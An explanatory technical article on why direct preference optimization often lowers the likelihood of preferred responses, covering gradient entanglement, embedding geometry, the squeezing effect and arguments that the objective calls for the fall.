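# Does it help or harm alignment when direct preference optimization lowers the likelihood of preferred responses?

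## What DPO trains and what is observed to fall

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and several developers still use it. DPO widens the gap in probability between the better response and the worse one, but it often makes both less likely than they were before training. Researchers disagree about whether this matters and whether to prevent it.

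### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −100.

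After training a model to predict large amounts of text, developers usually next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which each training step raises the likelihood of example responses. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ (many papers call the first "chosen" or "winning" and the second "losing"). The pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy if other models or people wrote them.

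Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y), so that the scores account for the raters' choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the second step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

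average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy that developers usually take just after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy by averaging log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that the trained model writes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

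### The loss and its margin

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without having the model write anything during training. The step that makes this possible is algebraic: the best model for the objective has a known formula in terms of the reward, so one can turn the formula round and write the reward in terms of the model. This gives the implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

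It is positive for a response that has become likelier than it was under the reference model and negative for one that has become less likely. (The full formula has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison of two responses.) Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model, and asking for the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

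L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ).

Training lowers the average of L over the dataset. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on this margin, so it doesn't change if the log-probabilities of both responses rise or fall by the same amount.

If β = 0.1 and the model starts identical to the reference, with both responses at a log-probability of −100, then both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If the preferred response then falls to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the implicit rewards become 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and 0.1 × (−30) = −3, which gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. Raising the preferred response to −90 and lowering the rejected one to −110 would instead give rewards of +1 and −1, with the same margin and loss.

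| | Preferred, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −110 | −130 | −1 and −3 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 | +1 and −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both rise | −70 | −90 | +3 and +1 | 2 | 0.127 |

A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a response about 22,000 times less likely. Over a 100-token response, that fall lowers the typical probability of a token only from 0.37 to 0.33.

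Rafailov and colleagues did not present DPO as a method that might lower the preferred response. They analysed the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training adjusts the model:

∇L = −β σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) × ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ).

Rafailov and colleagues read the first term in the last bracket as raising the likelihood of the preferred response and the second as lowering that of the rejected one. The factor in front makes the adjustment largest where the model ranks the pair wrongly. In the example above, this factor shrinks from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 at a margin of 2, however the model reached that margin. But the update follows the difference between the two terms, and where they overlap, it can lower both likelihoods. Elsewhere in the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues say more cautiously that the update raises the log-probability of the preferred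 response *relative to* the rejected one, and it is this weaker claim that has held up.

### Likelihood displacement

Reports of the fall came in a cluster in 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, list six papers from that year, with Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu as first authors, that had seen the probabilities of both responses tend to drop during training. One of the six therefore came from DPO's own first author. The papers disagreed about the cause. Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement and gave it a formal definition with two conditions. First, training has succeeded on its own terms, so that the loss is lower at the end than at the beginning. Second, the average log-probability of the preferred responses has gone down:

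average of log π_end(y⁺ | x) < average of log π_start(y⁺ | x),

where both averages run over all pairs in the training set. They also apply the term to a single pair whose preferred response has become less likely. An average can hide a good deal here, since some preferred responses may rise while most of them fall.

When training starts from the reference model, as it normally does, displacement is the same as a negative average implicit reward on the preferred responses. Common DPO code already computes this average, so a developer can see displacement in the training log. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, gives an example in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training. In a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, the margin widens while the log-probability of the preferred responses can still drift down.

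The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. With one-word answers, the amounts can be large. If training cuts the probability of the preferred answer "No" from 0.85 to 0.05 and the rejected word also becomes less likely, other words must gain at least 0.8 in total. A long response with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of roughly 4 × 10^(−44), so taking most of that away frees almost nothing. Training still changes the model's behaviour in this case because the same parameters produce every response. Adjusting them for two responses also shifts the probabilities of a great many others that appear in no training pair for the prompt and have no term in the loss.

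Displacement, as defined, is therefore not necessarily a fault. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. If a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never", displacement is benign when the model becomes more likely to answer "No" with a space in front of it, and catastrophic when it becomes more likely to answer "Yes". Both cases can produce identical curves for the preferred response, the rejected response and the loss, so telling them apart requires checking what the model now writes.

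### DPO in current post-training

DPO took some months to catch on because researchers first had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, dates its breakthrough to the model Zephyr-β in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the later models that used DPO or a variant of it. In 2025 and 2026, developers usually use DPO as one of several training stages, and they combine it with reinforcement learning in different orders.

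The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 83.9 to 80.6 before reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0. The developers also found that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after SFT. The preference pairs were off-policy. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred responses, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. These scores measure the effect of the whole DPO stage, including its data, so they don't isolate the effect of any fall in the likelihood of preferred responses.

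*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. AMD reused an Olmo 3 preference dataset to train it with DPO. Training converged, but the model was less accurate than it had been after SFT. A dense model, which has no router, showed no such loss under the same recipe. In the first run, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice sub-network than after SFT. When the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the sub-networks, that share fell to 5%, and DPO improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning. A drop in benchmark scores after DPO therefore doesn't prove harmful displacement, since something else in the training set-up can cause it.

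Mistral AI trained the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) with an online form of DPO. The current model generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, so every pair is on-policy. The loss weights each response by its estimated chance of being the better one, and any response stuck in an endless loop counts as the worse. This stage follows SFT in the instruction-following models and comes last, after reinforcement learning, in the reasoning models. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs.

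NVIDIA's use of DPO varies by model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which handles images, video and sound as well as text, uses DPO as the preference part of a combined loss. A second part of that loss accounts for the quality of responses as well as their ranking. Training applies this loss offline to visual tasks, before several rounds of reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the reinforcement learning phase has no DPO stage, and its preference training ends with RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also relies mainly on RLHF to train the model from which its successors learn to chat in line with human preferences.

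In the lecture, Lambert says he thinks DPO suits recipes that mix training data from many teacher models. In his view, it can produce a solid model but not the best one, and most large laboratories have the engineers to get more out of other methods.

Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the exact impact of the fall in preferred responses' likelihood "is not well known". He conjectures that this displacement may raise the probability of behaviour that the training data never addressed, and that it may help explain why online methods can outperform plain DPO.

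No one in the debate disputes that the likelihood of preferred responses often falls, or that the DPO loss permits it. Some researchers hold that the objective should produce this fall, or that the fall is beneficial, because the preferred responses in many datasets are no better than what the model would write anyway. Others argue that because the loss depends only on the margin between preferred and rejected responses, it doesn't control where the lost probability goes, and some of it can go to worse or unsafe answers. Researchers also disagree about whether training a model to keep preferred responses likely gives better results than using DPO without that constraint.

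## Why both likelihoods fall together and what rises instead

The same parameters produce both the preferred and rejected responses, so a training step that makes one less likely usually changes the other's likelihood too. The gradient of the DPO loss shows when this side effect is strong enough to make the preferred response less likely. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about where the lost probability goes. In one account, that depends on the geometry of the model's internal representations. In another, the probability goes to whichever answer was already the most likely.

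### One training step and two responses

Write m for the margin. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, a list of numbers giving how fast that log-probability changes as each parameter changes, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. The DPO gradient from the previous section then becomes

∇L = −β σ(−m) (g⁺ − g⁻).

A training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C = ηβσ(−m) is a positive number. To find how far this moves each response, one takes the inner product of the movement with that response's gradient, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a small step,

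change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C ( |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻ ),

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C ( g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|² ).

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's likelihood depends on the gradient of the other. The term |g⁺|² is how much training on the preferred response raises its likelihood. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same parameter changes would raise the likelihood of both responses. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected response then cancels some or all of the preferred response's increase.

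The log-probability of the preferred response falls when g⁺·g⁻ is greater than |g⁺|², and that of the rejected response falls when g⁺·g⁻ is less than |g⁻|², so both fall when |g⁺|² < g⁺·g⁻ < |g⁻|². Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.6. The preferred response's log-probability changes by C(1 − 1.6) = −0.6C and the rejected one's by C(1.6 − 4) = −2.4C, so the margin between them still grows by 1.8C. If the lengths were swapped, both log-probabilities would rise.

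When Yuan and colleagues trained on a dataset of summaries, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B, while the margin between them widened in both models. They report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which would explain why the two log-probabilities fall together more often than they rise together.

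### Words that both responses share

Yuan and colleagues studied which texts produce overlapping gradients by analysing a simplified model and a pair of responses that differ in one word in the middle. Before that word, the two responses have identical contexts and identical next words, so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel. At the differing word, DPO raises the probability of the preferred word. After it, both responses continue with the same words in slightly different contexts, and DPO pushes each word's probability up in the preferred response and down in the other. If the shared words are already more likely in the preferred response, the net effect is to lower their probability there. Over a long shared ending, these losses can outweigh the gain at the differing word.

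They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early, tiny language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". In a similar pair of sentences, the gradients pointed in opposite directions at the words "positive" and "negative", but in almost the same direction at some of the words the sentences shared.

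The order of these results fits the theory, but the exact condition did not predict them. In the runs with shared endings, the inner product stayed small enough to meet the condition for the preferred response's likelihood to rise, but that likelihood fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The condition shows the direction of the rejected response's effect, but it is less reliable for predicting whether a given run will lower the likelihood of preferred responses.

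### The geometry of single-word answers

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found that likelihoods also fell in pairs of one-word answers, which have no shared ending. Their account starts from the last stage of a language model. The model condenses the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding W_z. The inner product of h and W_z is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Razin and colleagues simplify the rest of the network by assuming training can adjust each hidden embedding directly.

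For a single pair of one-word answers, write π⁺ and π⁻ for their probabilities and W⁺ and W⁻ for their unembeddings. At any moment in training, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

u − (1 − π⁺ + π⁻) W⁺·W⁻ − Σ π(z) W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻),

where the sum runs over all other tokens z. The term u is never negative and pushes the preferred answer up. It equals

u = (1 − π⁺)|W⁺|² + π⁻|W⁻|² + (1 − π⁺ + π⁻)|h|².

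The preferred response can become less likely when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, or when likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. A second theorem shows that this direction also determines which tokens become more likely. The log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻), plus an amount that is the same for all of these tokens.

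The direction W⁺ − W⁻ may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. If two tokens are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point in a very different direction. A model with three tokens and two-dimensional embeddings can show this. In this example, DPO prefers "No" over "Never", and the hidden embedding is (3, 5). The difference between the two tokens' unembeddings is (1, 0) − (2, −1) = (−1, 1), so one full step in that direction moves the hidden embedding to (2, 6).

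| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Yes (unseen) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" has doubled from 2 to 4, so the step did what the loss rewards. But most of the gain went to "Yes", because its unembedding lines up with (−1, 1). As the hidden embedding moves from (3, 5) towards (2, 6), the probability of "No" first climbs to 0.88, because "Never" is losing probability faster than "Yes" is gaining it. The probability of "No" then falls, dropping below its starting value a little past the halfway point.

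The example holds the unembeddings fixed and moves only the hidden embedding. Training normally changes both, and changing the unembeddings contributes the |h|² part of u. With these numbers, that part would outweigh everything else at both the start and end of the step, and the likelihood of "No" would rise. Razin and colleagues also prove that if the hidden embedding is fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token can never become less likely. So when a preferred one-word answer does become less likely, the cause must be movement in the hidden embedding. The theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger in a full-sized network.

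### Single-word experiments on real models

Razin and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, open models from 2024. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They put each model through one round of SFT on one-word answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They did this for ten randomly chosen prompts per setting and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so that unstable training could not explain the result. They also repeated the experiment without SFT. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs.

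| Model | Preferred over rejected | After SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

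Earlier papers attributed the fall to the SFT stage, limited model capacity, many training examples or many tokens per response. None of these is necessary, since the fall also occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model with one prompt, one-word answers and no SFT.

The tokens that became more likely were often harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. But when the two answers were close in meaning, tokens with a different or opposite meaning also became more likely. After SFT, training OLMo-1B to answer "No" over "Never" raised the likelihood of "Yes", and training Llama-3-8B to answer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the likelihood of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" in some runs. Without SFT, only Gemma-2B showed notable gains of this kind. The geometry of the unembeddings is consistent with these results. In all six settings, W⁺ − W⁻ had a larger component at right angles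 to the preferred token's unembedding than along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component at right angles was 3.14 and the component along it was 0.16.

The table gives drops from a peak to a later low, not changes from the start of training to the end. The step-by-step results are milder. In four of the six settings after SFT, the preferred token was more likely at step 100 than before DPO began. "No" in Gemma-2B finished about 0.84 above its starting probability. In Llama-3-8B without SFT, "certain" had gained 0.93 by step 25 at the expense of "Sure", but "Sure" had recovered almost completely by step 100. The harmful gains could also be brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 of training towards "No", but by step 100 nearly all the probability was on lower-case or spaced forms of "no". The experiments show that DPO can move large amounts of probability to an opposite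 answer, but not that the probability stays there. A developer who stopped training at a different step would have got a different model.

### A similarity score for longer responses

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues prove a similar result in which hidden embeddings matter as well as unembeddings. The change in the preferred response now also depends on inner products between the hidden embeddings at every position of the two responses, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked. They therefore set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

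CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|².

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition but uses these sums instead of gradients. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

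To test the prediction, the researchers ranked 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated chatbot answers, by CHES score. They drew five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest percentiles, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. In all three models, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of preferred responses fell. That likelihood rose after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and fell steeply after training on the highest-scoring ones. The pattern held on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

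Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had linked to the fall in likelihood. The other was the inner product of the final hidden embeddings alone. Similar wording therefore predicts poorly which pairs cause the fall in ordinary chat data, even though it explains the fall for GPT-2 on near-identical sentences.

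Response length may explain part of the score's success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response did tend to be the longer one. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with a ranking by length alone, though they used a length-corrected version of CHES to filter data for an experiment on refusals.

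Other training pairs can also lower the likelihood of a preferred response. A pair can do this by rejecting the same answer for a different prompt, but Razin and colleagues show that it can happen even when the other pair doesn't reject that answer. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and "Yes" is preferred over "Maybe" for another. If the model currently gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, and represents the two prompts similarly, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt and shifts probability towards "Yes".

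The theory is weakest at predicting which responses become more likely. For one-word answers, it ranks every token in the vocabulary by its predicted change in likelihood. For longer responses, it gives a formula for the change in any given response's likelihood, but the coefficients can be positive or negative, and Razin and colleagues say they can't describe in general which kinds of response will become more likely.

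### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain that the lost probability goes to whichever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It happens because a training step that pushes down one output of a softmax lowers that output's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely output gets the biggest boost.

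Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes the last one down by one step of size 1 on the logits. The other three logits rise by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04, and the last falls by 0.99. After the softmax, the probabilities are 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The top token gains 0.09, of which only 0.008 comes from the token that training pushed down. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, which the update did not target. If the same step pushes down the top token instead, its probability falls to 0.74 and the other three gain.

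Ren and Sutherland prove that the pushed-down output always loses probability and that the most likely remaining output always gains it. They also find that the effect is stronger when the model's probabilities are more concentrated and when the pushed-down output was already unlikely. They use this to explain why off-policy pairs cause more trouble than on-policy ones. A model tends to give low probability to responses it didn't write, so a rejected response from another source usually starts out unlikely, and pushing it down further lowers the probability of everything except the model's most likely continuation.

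Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 training prompts, they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of each, and several unrelated texts. All of these became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response itself, whose fall was partly offset by DPO's direct upward push. To find what was rising, they took the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, faster than SFT raised the preferred responses (from −130 to −90). Because the tokens were chosen position by position, the model might never write the sequence as a whole. Ren and Sutherland think this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could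 explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO no longer pushes down responses that are already very unlikely. The likelihood of other responses then fell more slowly. The models were slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers. After four passes of DPO, their answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3.

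Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full cause of displacement, because Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push on the rejected response, while DPO also pushes the preferred response up. The proof assumes one-word answers and a fixed hidden embedding. Under those conditions, the two pushes cancel on every token outside the pair. The preferred logit rises and the rejected one falls, so the preferred answer becomes more likely. This cancellation requires both pushes to act in the same context. In longer responses, the contexts differ after the first differing word, so squeezing can still occur. Ren and Sutherland note that the combined effect of both pushes in long responses is more complicated than their proof.

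The two accounts predict that different tokens will gain probability. In the three-token example, squeezing would move probability from "Never" to "No", the most likely token, and "Yes" would become less likely. Under the geometric account, "Yes" grows fastest, even though it started as the least likely of the three, because its unembedding points in the direction that training moves the hidden embedding. The difference matters for safety because an answer the model almost never gave can become common if geometry dominates. If squeezing dominates, DPO mostly strengthens habits the model already had, so a developer can see the likely result by sampling from the model beforehand. The single-word experiments support the geometric account where the hidden embedding can move, and the tracking experiments fit squeezing in long off-policy responses. Neither group tested both predictions on the same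 runs.

### Studies of the training path since 2025

Later studies have mostly followed the squeezing account and examined when in training the damage occurs. Mouiche and Bahi (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026) trained Pythia-410M on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Preferred responses fell by 11.90 in log-probability and rejected ones by 26.35, while the most likely sequence rose by 5.85. Unrelated responses fell by 27.55, slightly more than the rejected responses that training was meant to suppress.

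They argue that the harm comes late, once a rejected response is already very unlikely. Pushing it down further then teaches the model little and makes other responses less likely too. To test this, they multiplied the rejected response's part of the margin by a factor that shrinks towards zero once the typical probability of its tokens drops below about 0.1. The log-probability of preferred responses then rose by 1.17 and that of unrelated ones fell by only 1.42, with a final margin of 8.48 instead of 14.45. This is good evidence that late pushes on unlikely responses cause much of the harm, although the factor does more than weaken those pushes. It also keeps the measured margin small, which prolongs the upward push on the preferred response.

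The same experiments cast doubt on the earlier remedy. With SFT on both responses, preferred responses fell by 12.20, about the same as without it, though unrelated responses fell less than they had without it (by 20.27). The effect also varied greatly between models trained on the same data, with preferred responses falling by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The small fall in LLaMA-7B is only weak reassurance, because its rejected responses fell by just 0.88, so training had barely separated the pairs. Mouiche and Bahi also reproduced squeezing in a small classifier, but they used only downward pushes, so that test doesn't answer the objection about the upward push.

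*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing at the same stage of training in models that handle images. It begins when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already ranks well below the preferred response. The factor σ(−m) in the DPO gradient should make the update small in such cases, but it often doesn't shrink fast enough.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains mathematically why the downward pushes become excessive. They make the residual, the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the training target, grow fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The paper proposes using sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss, and its analysis predicts that this weakens squeezing.

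Other methods that lower the likelihood of some responses may have the same problem as DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new responses throughout training. It defines an influence score for each token, which can be used to identify harmful tokens before the model is updated on them.

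## The argument that DPO's objective calls for the fall

Overlapping gradients explain how a preferred response can lose probability, but not whether it should. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that it should, at least in the usual set-up, where SFT on the preferred responses comes before DPO. Their argument combines this practice with an identity about averages. A related argument starts from the formula for the best possible model and gives the exact condition under which a response should become less likely.

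### An average that must go down

Suppose the reference model writes many responses to a prompt, and someone tracks their average implicit reward as training changes the model. From the definition of the KL divergence,

average of β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where the average runs over the responses that the reference model writes. (The penalty in RLHF has the two models the other way round.) A KL divergence is zero when two models are identical and positive otherwise. The average implicit reward therefore starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference, whatever it has learned.

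This happens because losing probability lowers a response's log-probability by more than gaining the same amount raises it. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, their log-probabilities change by +0.18 and −0.22. The average change is −0.02, even though no probability has gone to any other response.

The identity applies to responses that the reference model writes, while displacement concerns preferred responses in a dataset, but SFT can connect the two. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference or, if that model isn't available, running SFT on the preferred responses to make one. SFT teaches this model to write responses like the preferred ones, so one can treat them as a rough sample of its output. Their average implicit reward should then be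 close to −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can only go down from zero.

### Runs with and without SFT

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a rejected summary. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred summaries stayed above zero. They also tested contrastive preference learning, a related method, on data from a robot picking objects out of a bin. Implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it.

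The identity also holds in the runs without SFT, so the base model's own typical responses must lose log-probability on average. But a base model rarely writes anything like the summaries in the dataset, so those summaries can gain probability while the text it used to write loses it.

These results suggest that DPO removes excess probability that SFT had placed on its training data. SFT raises the likelihood of a response because the response is in the dataset, without comparing it to other answers. A reference model trained this way may give the preferred responses more probability than other answers of the same quality, and DPO then removes some of the excess. Under this reading, displacement undoes only part of what SFT did. If SFT raises a response's log-probability from −140 to −90 and DPO lowers it to −110, the response counts as displaced, although it is still far more likely than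 before SFT.

The runs are consistent with this interpretation, but they compare two different starting models, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. A more direct test would start from one reference model and check whether DPO lowers the likelihood of responses the model saw during SFT more than that of equally good responses it didn't see.

The step from the reference model's responses to the preferred ones is also only approximate. If p is the distribution that the preferred responses come from, then exactly

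average of log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) = KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π).

A fall is unavoidable only when KL(p ‖ π_ref) is zero, which would require SFT to reproduce the source of the preferred responses perfectly. Otherwise, the preferred responses become more likely on average whenever DPO brings the model closer to that source than SFT did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, accordingly uses an approximation sign in the relation.

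On-policy pairs weaken the argument further. If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, the identity applies to the preferred and rejected responses taken together. Apart from any memorisation of the training pairs, this gives

average implicit reward of preferred responses = (average margin) / 2 − β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The rejected responses must become less likely, but the preferred ones become more likely if half the margin is larger than the KL term. The identity doesn't determine which of the two is larger.

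SFT also can't be the only cause of displacement, since Razin and colleagues found it in base models that had skipped SFT.

### When the best policy lowers a preferred response

A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on SFT. DPO shares the RLHF objective, and the policy (the model's distribution over responses) that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

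β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The left-hand side is the implicit reward under the best policy. A response therefore loses probability exactly when its reward is below β log Z(x), whether or not it was the preferred response in its pair. This threshold depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the DPO loss.

The threshold is fairly demanding. Averaging the last equation over the reference model's responses and applying the KL identity gives

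β log Z(x) = (average reward of the reference model's responses) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

A response whose reward only equals the reference model's average must therefore lose probability, unless every response has the same reward. A preferred response gains probability only if its reward exceeds that average by a certain amount, and having a higher reward than one rejected response does not guarantee that.

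Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and β is 1. Raters have compared A with B and usually preferred A, but C appears in no pair. Then

Z = 0.4 × e¹ + 0.4 × e⁰ + 0.2 × e² = 2.97,

and the threshold is log 2.97 = 1.09. A's reward of 1 is just below it, so the best policy lowers A from 0.40 to 0.37. It also lowers B to 0.13 and raises C to 0.50. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 1.36. After subtracting the KL penalty, the objective still improves from 0.80 to 1.09. The preferred answer becomes less likely because a better answer exists outside the pair.

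In this case, preventing the fall would barely lower the objective. If A has to stay at 0.40, the best choice for B and C gives an objective of 1.085 instead of 1.087. The reduction would be larger if A were further below the threshold.

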